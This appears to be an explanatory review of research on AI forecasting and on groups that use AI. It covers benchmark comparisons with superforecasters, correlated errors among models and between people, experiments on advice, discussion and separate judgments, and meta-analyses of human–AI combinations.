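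The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions about the future. In July 2026, its paper *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems could no longer be statistically distinguished from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median even on questions drawn from prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of events. Many more systems ranked above the superforecasters on questions generated from data series such as economic statistics, where it helps to be able to look up a lot of history.

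The comparison is weakest on the human side. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it relies on a statistical extrapolation to compare them with systems answering questions two years later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with old human forecasts. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own company and has an interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same problem among its caveats and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* also argued that superforecasters still led clearly on market questions, but Cassi's July result has made that objection out of date.

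High scores on market questions may also come largely from the market price. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price, so they can benefit from the traders' judgment by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that 442 forecasters scored worse than the price they were given. No forecaster reliably beat it after a correction for the number tested, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median both came close.

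The forecasting website Metaculus has people and bots answer the same questions at the same time, which avoids the frozen record. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros") compete against automated forecasters ("bots") that can't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus combines the Pros' forecasts into one and does the same for the ten bots that did best on other questions. In the table, 0 means the two teams did equally well, and negative numbers mean the Pros did better.

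| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1. A gap that small would arise by chance more than nine times in ten if the teams were equally good, but this doesn't prove that they are. In the spring, when the teams shared 99 questions, Metaculus calculated a 95 percent interval from −4.87 to +2.37 for the gap between them, so either team could have had a modest lead. In the summer, four of the ten individual Pros beat every bot.

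In the spring season of the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, people took the first two places and an AI took third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot led the summer standings and AI systems held five of the top ten places. Those standings were not final, and de Neufville works with a company that builds such systems. Each season has about fifty questions, so luck has a lot to do with who wins.

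These results put the best AI systems level with the best human forecasters, or close enough that a season of questions can't separate them. Most of these systems are specialized programs that run a general model through a long research process. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ordinary chatbots are only about six months behind them. A chatbot is therefore likely to forecast better than any member of an ordinary committee that consults it.

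### Do people add anything to a strong AI?

Suppose people working alone have a Brier score of 0.18 (lower is better), an AI alone scores 0.10, and people who consult the AI score 0.12. An experiment that only compared people with and without AI would show a large improvement, but it wouldn't show that people with AI did worse than the AI alone. Including the AI alone as a baseline matters more as AI gets stronger.

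Csaszar and colleagues made that comparison with 30 technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in the autumn of 2025. The task was to predict which would raise the most. The projects had launched after the AI models' training ended, and the researchers registered all the predictions before the fundraising closed. The predictions were all based on the same summaries of about 500 words, which left out the projects' names and how much they had raised so far.

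Each AI model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, with the order reversed the second time, for a total of 870 comparisons. Its ranking ordered the projects by the number of comparisons they won. A crowd of 346 managers divided up the same comparisons, making three each. Three investors with business-school training ranked all the projects on paper, while on camera and without using any technology.

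| | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Crowd of managers | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |
| Best model and best investor combined | 0.67 | not reported |

Combining the best investor with the best model produced a worse ranking than the model alone. Larger combinations, including one of all the people and models, also did worse than the best model. The only pairing that did slightly better combined two strong models and scored 0.77, but that gain could be due to chance.

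Adding a weaker forecaster to a stronger one can help if their mistakes differ enough. If two standardized rankings correlate with the truth at 0.74 and 0.45, and with each other at *c*, their simple average correlates with the truth at (0.74 + 0.45)/√(2 + 2*c*). A result of 0.67 implies that *c* was about 0.58, the top of the range the paper gives for agreement between investors and leading models. If *c* had been below about 0.29, the average would have beaten the model's 0.74. At 0.58, even an ideal weighting would have given the investor almost no influence. This suggests that the investor's ranking mostly contained information already in the model's, plus extra errors.

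The design made that outcome more likely, because the investors had no information that the models lacked. In a real investment committee, somebody may have met the founders or used the product, and hidden-profile tasks likewise give people facts of their own to contribute. The researchers also combined finished rankings, so they didn't test whether people and AI would do better by discussing the projects.

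Luck also affects the result. The researchers identified the best model and the best investor after seeing the scores, choosing from about 20 models but only three investors. The gap between the two would arise by chance about 6 times in 100. In a repeat with 26 other projects, the models' ranking changed considerably (its correlation with the first ranking was 0.54), though Gemini 2.5 Pro was still among the strongest. Someone choosing a model in advance might not have picked the winner, so averaging several strong models is more attractive than it looks in hindsight.

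The managers also looked much better on another measure. The five projects that the crowd ranked highest raised 85 percent as much as the true top five, while the best investor's picks raised 50 percent as much. An investor cares more about finding the few big successes than about sorting the failures. But one project raised about two-fifths of the top five's total, so this measure depends heavily on whether a forecaster picked it.

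Alur and colleagues found a case in which a weaker forecaster did help. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, their AI system did slightly worse than the market price, but combining the two did better than the price alone, so the AI contributed something that the traders had missed. In the study by Zöller and colleagues, physicians likewise contributed something that language models had missed.

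People should help most when they are about as good as the AI and reach their forecasts differently. If two forecasters both score 0.10 and their probabilities typically differ by 0.2, their average will score about 0.09. The Metaculus Pros and bots are now close enough in skill that combining their forecasts could produce such a gain, and shared questions would be a simple way to test this. Adding many weaker forecasters can make a team perform worse. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far below the team of the best ten.

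### Leaked answers

Waiting for events is slow, so researchers often run *back-tests*, in which they ask an AI about past events and try to hide everything published after a chosen date. Back-tests give up the main advantage of forecasting tasks, which is that the answers don't exist yet. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish two kinds of leak. Later information can get into the material the AI reads, for example through an old news page that was later updated. The outcome can also be in the AI's training data, as the winner of the 2024 American election would be for a model trained in 2025.

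Small leaks can matter because forecasters' scores are so close. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in a back-test on two sets of ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters' median was 0.111. It also reports that leaks affected 1.65 percent of the system's search results. If leaks gave away the answers to 3 percent of the questions, and those questions were of average difficulty, the score would improve by about 0.003, which is as large as the gap. The system's developers also tested it on 64 live markets, where such leaks were impossible, but that was too few to distinguish its performance from the market's.

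In an experiment with human participants, a leak would inflate the apparent benefit of AI help, just as a memorized survival ranking would. The studies by Schoenegger et al. and Csaszar et al. both avoided this by asking about events that had not yet happened.

### Too few questions

The 991 participants in the experiment with chatbots answered only six questions. The experiment's very small p-values mean that other people would probably show the same pattern on the same questions. They are much weaker evidence about other questions, and recruiting more participants would not have changed that. Removing one of the six questions reversed the order of the two assistants.

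Smaller differences in accuracy take more questions to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an AI whose Brier score is truly 0.02 better than the market's needs about 350 resolved questions to have an 80 percent chance of showing it. For an advantage of 0.01, it needs about four times as many. A season of 99 shared questions on Metaculus can therefore reveal only a large difference.

Related questions make the problem worse, because forecasts on them tend to be right or wrong together. Alexander writes that top forecasters, human and AI alike, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one. Events with a 5 percent chance sometimes happen, so one miss proves little. But a forecaster who underestimates AI progress will do badly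 on twenty questions about AI at once, and those twenty results are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty.

### Slow answers and questions that nobody can score

Forecasting research tends to lag behind the technology. A new system must wait 50 days for a place on ForecastBench's main leaderboard. Schoenegger and colleagues' questions resolved within six weeks, but better models were available by the time the journal version appeared in 2025. Researchers can get results sooner by choosing questions that resolve quickly, but those questions matter less. Alur and colleagues complain that existing benchmarks include chess players' ratings and podcast rankings.

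Groups that make decisions usually need conditional forecasts. A committee wants to know what will happen if it hires one candidate rather than another, but only the forecast for the option it chooses can ever be scored. Alexander reports in a November 2026 article that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now working with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. This lets them score forecasts for both choices, though only for events in a game.

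Some long-range forecasts may not be checkable within anyone's career. Astral Codex Ten describes asking two AI forecasters whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Their estimates were 7 and 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10 percent. This agreement is reassuring only if the three estimates were independent, and all three may have relied on the same evidence and habits of thought. Until 2040, anyone deciding whether to believe the forecasts can judge them only by the reasoning behind them, much like a person overseeing an AI on a question that no expert can answer.

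## Can AI make each member more accurate and the group less so?

Yes, because the accuracy of a group's combined answer depends on both how large its members' errors are and how much those errors have in common. If everyone consults the same AI, each person may get closer to the truth while the group picks up the AI's mistakes, which averaging can't remove. Experiments have found that this harm outweighs the benefit in some cases but not others.

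### How shared errors limit an average

Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity and a researcher averages their answers. None of them is biased, so each person's errors average zero over many questions. Each person's errors have variance *v*, which here equals the average squared error. Any two people's errors have correlation *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

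The error of the average is the sum of everyone's errors divided by *n*. Squaring that sum gives *n* terms in which a person's error multiplies itself, each worth *v* on average, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms in which it multiplies someone else's, each worth *rv*. The expected squared error of the average is therefore

[*nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rv*]/*n*² = *v*[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

Adding people shrinks (1 − *r*)/*n* but does nothing to *r*, so even an enormous group keeps an error of *rv*.

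With ten people, *v* = 1 and *r* = 0.2, the group's error is 0.28. Suppose AI advice cuts *v* to 0.7 but raises *r* to 0.6. Each person's error falls by 30 percent, but the group's error rises by 60 percent, to 0.45. How much the group's error changes depends on the size of the group.

| People in the group | Group's error without AI | Group's error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
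| 3 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

A pair still gains from this advice, but a group of three loses slightly. The group of ten would break even if the correlation rose only to 0.33.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate, that every pair's errors are equally correlated and that nobody is biased. A shared bias adds its square to each person's error and to the group's. If the AI also pushed everyone's estimates up by 0.3, the errors in the example would grow by 0.09, to 0.79 for individuals and 0.54 for the group of ten. The overconfident assistant in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment probably introduced this kind of bias.

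*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) explains a related rule that needs none of these assumptions. The squared error of a group's average always equals the members' average squared error minus their diversity, meaning their average squared distance from the group's mean. The group therefore gets worse whenever diversity falls by more than the members' average squared error. In the group of ten, advice reduces the average squared error by 0.30 but reduces diversity by 0.47, from 0.72 to 0.25, so the group's squared error rises by 0.17.

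### Good advice for one person can be bad for the group

The example takes the higher correlation as given. To see where it might come from, suppose everyone moves a fraction *w* of the way from their own estimate to the AI's, and the AI's errors are unrelated to theirs. The group's average then moves by the same fraction. If the unaided group's error is *G* and the AI's is *s*, the advised group's error is

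(1 − *w*)²*G* + *w*²*s*

The same ten people, with individual errors of 1 and a group error of 0.28, now consult an AI that is exactly as accurate as one person (*s* = 1). Each person does best by moving halfway to the AI's estimate, which cuts their own error to 0.5. If everyone does so, the group's error rises to 0.32, because the AI's single estimate then has half the weight in the final answer. The group would do best if everyone moved only 22 percent of the way, which would reduce its error to 0.22.

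In this model, advice can harm the group only if the AI is less accurate than the average of the group's unaided estimates. An AI with an error of 0.2 would improve the group even if everyone copied it exactly. The risk is therefore greatest when the AI is accurate enough for individuals to want its advice but less accurate than that average. As AI improves, fewer groups will be in that position, although people who copy a strong AI still discard any information they had that the AI lacked.

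### Two opposite results from people who took advice

In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) tested whether people who take AI advice lose their "unique human knowledge", meaning what they know that the AI doesn't. In their experiments, advice made individuals more accurate, but it also made their choices more alike and reduced their unique knowledge. When the researchers simulated crowds from the experimental data, the crowds with AI advice did far worse than those without it. Personalizing the advice, so that people did not converge on the same answers, worked well for both individuals and crowds.

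A later experiment found that AI advice could make errors *less* alike. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 336 medical trainees in China to judge whether nodules on 30 lung scans were malignant. The answer key came from tissue examined after surgery or, for benign nodules, from three years without significant change. The AI outlined each nodule and estimated the chance of cancer, and classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly. The researchers randomly assigned trainees to have the AI during a short training workshop, during the diagnoses, during both or not at all. They then calculated how accurate every possible committee of three from the same condition would have been by majority vote.

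| When trainees had AI | Individuals right | Committees right | Committees if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Unaided trainees gained only 2.7 percentage points from voting, because they tended to misread the same scans. When one trainee misread a scan, an average of 47 of the other 83 also misread it, compared with about 27 if errors had been spread randomly across scans. When trainees used AI during diagnosis, the average was 26, compared with about 20 at random, and voting added 7.1 points.

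The AI seems to have corrected mistakes that the trainees already shared, including a tendency to call benign nodules malignant. Its own mistakes spread less widely. Trainees who had AI only during diagnosis disagreed with it 67 percent of the time when it was wrong and 23 percent when it was right. The AI was also more accurate than the unaided committees (83 percent compared with 70.5 percent), so the simple model of advice-taking predicts a gain.

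When members used AI only in training, the committees still improved, but the gap between actual committees and independent ones widened slightly, from 5.1 to 6.4 points, perhaps because everyone had learned the same lessons from the AI. In a second experiment, trainees who used the AI for the first 15 scans were more accurate and shared fewer errors when they worked without it on the next 15.

Committees whose members had AI in both phases beat both the unaided committees and the AI alone, so they showed synergy. But with only 30 scans, the AI's accuracy is uncertain, and a different set might have changed the ranking. The result also doesn't refute Fügener and colleagues, because shared errors hurt a crowd of fifty more than a committee of three, and people doing other tasks may start with fewer errors in common.

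### Would it help to consult different models?

Having members consult different AIs instead of sharing one helps only if the models make different mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved questions from Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

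Such figures are easier to interpret as an *effective number* of judges, the number of independent judges whose average would be equally accurate. For *n* judges with correlation *r*, the variance formula gives *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 count as about 1.2 independent judges (Spiro gives 1.3), and ten people with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 3.6.

The correlation of 0.77 overstates how far the models shared mistakes, because forecasting errors include luck. Two perfect forecasters would both give 70 percent to an event with a 70 percent chance. If it didn't happen, both would be off by 0.7. Their errors would match on every question, although neither had made a mistake. Spiro compares 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 in human crowds, but those come from earlier research, not from people answering the same 568 questions.

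Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 Metaculus questions, Spiro compared the community's forecast just before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with its forecast from February 2023 onward. Forecasts had moved toward the answers AI models would give, but also toward the truth. After adjusting for the movement toward the truth, Spiro found no significant shift toward the models' answers.

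This is weak evidence that people were unaffected. If the true effect was as large as the estimate, the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting it. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would raise that to 80 percent, but the reported standard error implies that it would take about 1,300. The forecasters had also had access to ChatGPT for only a few months, and the models that Spiro tested did not exist yet. Metaculus users had good reason to ignore AI in any case, since the community's Brier score was 0.084 and the best of the three models scored 0.161 (lower is better). Heavy reliance on AI would do the most harm when the model is that much worse than the crowd.

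Newer models still share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs with known answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Chance does not explain the overlap, but errors in the answer key could explain some of it. If the key is wrong about a pair, all three models can be right and still appear to share a mistake. The models made so few errors that each such case could affect the result.

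Models from different companies may still make the same errors. In Hossain and colleagues' test, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three models from Google did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. In one set of tests, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

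Adding weaker models can make a panel much more independent but only slightly more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. A panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3 percent. In the variance formula, the weaker models lower *r* but raise *v*. In Csaszar and colleagues' venture tournament, combining the best investor's ranking with the best model's gave a worse result than the model's ranking alone.

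Differences between models' forecasts help a group most when the models are similarly skilled. Aitchison and colleagues combined up to five forecasts per question from a pool of five models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate on its own, but its forecasts were less like the others'. Leaving it out of the best combination lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always guessing 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other. The researchers chose the best combination and measured these losses on the same 113 questions, so the ranking might not hold on other questions. They also work for Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters.

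### Combining judgments made separately

An AI can contribute to a group's answer without advising anyone, as in the medical study by Zöller and colleagues. Physicians had entered 40,762 diagnoses of the written cases on a website where they practise their skills, and many had ranked several possibilities by likelihood. The researchers asked each of the five language models for its five most likely diagnoses.

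To combine these lists, the researchers first matched every diagnosis to SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that groups different names for the same disease under one code. A diagnosis then earned 1 point for each list on which it came first, ½ for second place, ⅓ for third, and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight for the physician or model that made the list. All physicians had the same weight, since many had diagnosed only a few cases, and each model had its own. The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest.

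Suppose one physician lists pneumonia and then asthma, another lists bronchitis and then pneumonia, and a model lists heart failure and then pneumonia. With equal weights, pneumonia scores 2 and no other diagnosis scores more than 1. Pneumonia wins even though only one of the three put it first, because the other two put different diagnoses first. If the model had listed bronchitis instead of heart failure, bronchitis and pneumonia would have tied.

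Mixed groups benefited from this kind of scatter in errors, because a physician and a model were less likely to share a wrong first choice than two models were. When a physician failed to list the correct diagnosis, a model listed it 31 to 51 percent of the time, depending on the model. Even groups of five physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 22 percent of cases, and models listed it in 17 to 32 percent of those. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

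The physicians and the models gave their diagnoses separately, and the researchers formed the groups afterwards on a computer. The study is therefore evidence for counting an AI as a separate voter, not for using one as an adviser. If physicians had read the AI's list first, they might have dropped some of the correct diagnoses it had missed. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* notes that the cases were written descriptions rather than real patients. Editors had selected the cases partly for their educational value, and Zöller and colleagues think the gains in practice would probably be smaller.

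*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) directly compared separate judgments with AI advice, using ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. With separate judgments, a person and an AI each judge a case alone. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen no advice decides. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

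| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Final answer right if the AI was right | Final answer right if the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person saw the AI's advice and decided | 34% | 80% |
| A second person decided without advice | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answers, whether or not the AI was right. This limits how far an AI's errors can spread, but it also means people lose the benefit of good advice. The AI was right in about 62 percent of disagreements. The second person's decision was also correct about 62 percent of the time overall, compared with 52 percent for people with advice. Always siding with the AI would therefore have done as well as asking the second person, at least on average across the datasets. The comparison also favours separate judgments, because that method needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, while the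 advised people worked alone.

### Does discussion help or harm?

Discussion can make members' errors more alike, but it can also expose mistakes that averaging their answers would not correct. Researchers have recently tested this with groups of AI models, which they can copy exactly to see what happens when every member is identical.

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 Metaculus questions. Each model made a forecast, read the other two members' forecasts and reasons, and updated its own. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others contained three copies of one model. Group members had either the same background information or different pieces of it. The researchers scored each group's median forecast by *log loss*, a penalty that grows as the forecast gives a lower probability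 to what happened.

| Group | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Only the first change was statistically significant (p = 0.017), and it would not have been if the researchers had corrected for running four tests. The improvement was also small, about 4 percent. But the pattern makes sense, since a model has little to learn from a copy of itself. As Xu and colleagues point out, the study didn't measure whether the different models' errors were actually more distinct. It also couldn't show whether discussion helps models pool facts, because the background information did not significantly improve their forecasts.

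Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, adapted a procedure that had worked with people. Three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, answered a question alone, exchanged short messages until they agreed or had each sent ten, and then answered it again privately. In the first study, they estimated the number of plastic disks in photographs of a jar. The researchers measured the squared error of the estimates' logarithms, so that an error of a factor of two counted equally for large and small numbers.

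| Estimate | Average error |
|---|---|
| One model before discussion | 0.230 |
| Average of the three models before discussion | 0.195 |
| The three models' agreed answer | 0.164 |
| One model after discussion | 0.159 |

Averaging removed only 15 percent of the individual error. By the variance formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.77 between the models' errors, if shared bias counts as correlation. Discussion reduced error more, probably because the models could challenge an estimate that averaging would have included. Showing the models each other's numbers without discussion also helped, but less than discussion did.

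In the second study, the models rated 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Reviewers had chosen half of the papers for oral presentations and rejected the other half. The models' agreed rating predicted the reviewers' verdict better than the average of their first ratings did. This is a weaker test than counting disks, because reviewers often disagree about papers and the models may have seen the verdicts in training. After discussion, the models mostly repeated the rating they had agreed on, so averaging their new ratings would add almost no accuracy. Any further gain has to come from combining groups that haven't talked to one another. In both studies, averaging the agreed answers of several separate groups was more accurate than averaging the first answers of all their members.

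Copies of one model gained nothing from discussion in either study. But the best single model, working alone, beat the mixed groups in both. The best model was Gemini for the disks and Claude for the papers, so someone choosing in advance might have picked the wrong one. All the models were small, and the photographs showed only 14 different quantities of disks, so the results may not apply to stronger models or other kinds of question.

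### What an experiment should record

An experiment that records only final answers can't show whether advice made members' errors more alike. Members should answer privately before they see the AI's advice, again after they see it, and once more after any discussion. At each stage, the researcher can then calculate the members' average error, the correlation between their errors, and the error of their combined answer under a rule chosen in advance. Recording the AI's answers too lets the researcher check whether new shared errors came from it. In a forecasting experiment, some of the correlation will come from luck, so the researcher should compare aided and unaided people on the same questions.

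Measuring the correlation between two people's errors takes many questions. If the measured correlation is 0.6, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.95 with six questions and from about 0.46 to 0.71 with 100. Experiments in which each group makes a single decision, as in most hidden-profile studies, can't measure the correlation for any particular group.

Shared errors also mean that ten judges who answer 100 questions do not supply 1,000 independent results. Hossain and colleagues compared a test that counted every vote separately with one that counted each question once. For one type of question, 28 percent of their simulated comparisons were significant only under the test that counted every vote.

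Asking people to answer before they see the advice may change the result. People who have committed to an answer tend to defend it, as the students in Faulmüller and colleagues' experiment did, so they may follow the AI less than they would in ordinary use. The experiment would then understate both the value of good advice and the spread of the AI's mistakes. Some groups should therefore see the advice without answering first. The researcher can't measure how these groups' answers changed, but can still compare their combined accuracy with that of the other groups.

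## Which experimental designs show that AI caused a gain or a loss?

Whether AI helped or harmed a group depends on what the researcher compares the group with. Suppose groups of three answer 100 questions with a chatbot's help and get 60 right. The table gives invented scores for other ways of answering the same questions.

| Who answers | Right out of 100 | Difference for the group with AI |
|---|---|---|
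| Group without AI | 45 | +15 |
| Three people who vote without talking | 50 | +10 |
| Group with a written reminder to share facts | 52 | +8 |
| Group with a human facilitator | 58 | +2 |
| One person with AI | 66 | −6 |
| AI alone | 70 | −10 |

The chatbot's maker and a critic could both truthfully report the result, the maker as a gain of 15 points and the critic as a loss of 10. The gain matters to a group deciding whether to use the chatbot, and the loss to an employer deciding whether to call a meeting at all.

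### What each comparison rules out

With random assignment, a comparison with **unaided groups** can't be skewed by better groups choosing to use the AI. But it doesn't show which part of the help mattered, because any message on the screen might make people slow down or remember that their colleagues know different things.

Comparing an AI facilitator with a **written reminder** tests whether the AI helps more than simply encouraging people to share what they know. In the city experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, groups that saw a one-sentence reminder mentioned 1.3 more facts than unaided groups, though this difference could be due to chance. Groups with an AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more facts than unaided groups and 1.6 more than groups with the reminder. The reminder may therefore have produced almost half of the gain seen with the AI.

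A condition with a **human facilitator** shows whether the benefit comes from AI or from having anyone in that role. Córdova and colleagues left this condition out because most meetings have no facilitator. Their hiring experiment can therefore show that AI facilitation beats none, but not that it beats a colleague in the same role. The comparison also depends on the human facilitator's skill. Alsobay and colleagues used untrained participants, while the professionals they found on one American listing site mostly charged between $1,500 and $3,000 a day.

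A **nominal group** shows how much of the score comes from combining several people's answers rather than from discussion. It takes almost no extra work, because the researcher can calculate it from answers that members give privately before they talk. If the AI has its own answer, the researcher can count that as an extra vote. If a group that discusses the problem with the AI does no better than the nominal group, the discussion has added nothing.

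The **one person with AI** condition shows whether adding the other members is worth their time. In the invented example, adding two colleagues to a person with a chatbot lowers the score by six points.

Comparing the assisted group with **AI alone** tests for synergy, but the AI needs the same information as the group. An AI facilitator that starts with no facts about the candidates could only guess. A more useful baseline would give the AI the transcript of an unaided group's discussion and have it choose a candidate. If it picks the right candidate when the group picked the wrong one, the members had shared enough facts but failed to use them.

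### Helping people and beating the better party

Most experiments on people working with AI have found that people do better with AI than without it, but that either the people or the AI alone would have done better than the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which scored people alone, AI alone and people with AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updated this work in October 2026 with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost all of them new and all about generative AI.

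Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations so that researchers can combine experiments that were scored differently. The brackets show 95 percent intervals.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

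The 2024 paper calls an improvement over people alone *human augmentation*. On average, it found augmentation but no synergy. The average loss was slightly larger for tasks that involved choosing among fixed options (−0.27), as most tests of group judgment do. Tasks that involved creating something showed a gain of 0.19, which could be due to chance.

Combining people and AI beat either alone when people were better at the task (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two of the three tasks in an experiment that used the same design for each.

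| | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this. If people and the AI made mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right about 88 percent of the time on the reviews and 95 percent on the birds. Someone who always knew which to trust could reach those scores. People using the AI came close with the birds but fell 19 points short with the reviews.

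Comparing people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone is slightly too strict, because researchers identify the better one after seeing the scores. That can explain a small loss when people and AI are about equally good, but not a pattern in which accuracy falls below a strong AI's whenever people make the final decision. People made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis.

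Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the update included a score for AI alone, so the rest can't show whether people should have left the task to the AI. The update relied on AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The agents accepted only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the results must come from models that newer ones have surpassed. Neither paper's main results separate groups that discuss a problem from individuals, so those results are indirect evidence about committees.

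### When people can't get the answer out of the AI

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports an Oxford experiment that found an especially wide gap between an AI's own score and the scores of people who used it. The experiment tested individuals, not groups. In 2024, the researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants listed the conditions they suspected and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home.

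| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without an assigned model did significantly better at naming relevant conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of people who had one. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message contained only part of the necessary information. People then left many of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people listed an average of 1.33. A shorter list is less likely to include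 a correct condition, so some of the drop in accuracy at this step may come from the scoring rather than from poor judgment.

The models working alone received the whole scenario at once, so their score shows what they could do with a complete description, which a worried patient may not give. The comparison group could search the internet, so the experiment doesn't show that a model is worse than no help at all. Later models may be better at asking for missing symptoms. Still, a researcher who had tested only the models would have expected nearly everyone to name a relevant condition.

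### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

An average score can hide a large gain on some questions and a large loss on others. Suppose the AI in the invented experiment is right on 70 questions and wrong on 30.

| | Right when the AI is right | Right when the AI is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group without AI | 35 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 45 |
| Group with AI | 56 of 70 | 4 of 30 | 60 |

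The AI raises accuracy by 30 percentage points on the questions it gets right and lowers it by 20 points on the ones it gets wrong. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right on only 30 questions, the group would score five points lower with it than without it. The AI has to be right more than 40 percent of the time to raise the group's average score.
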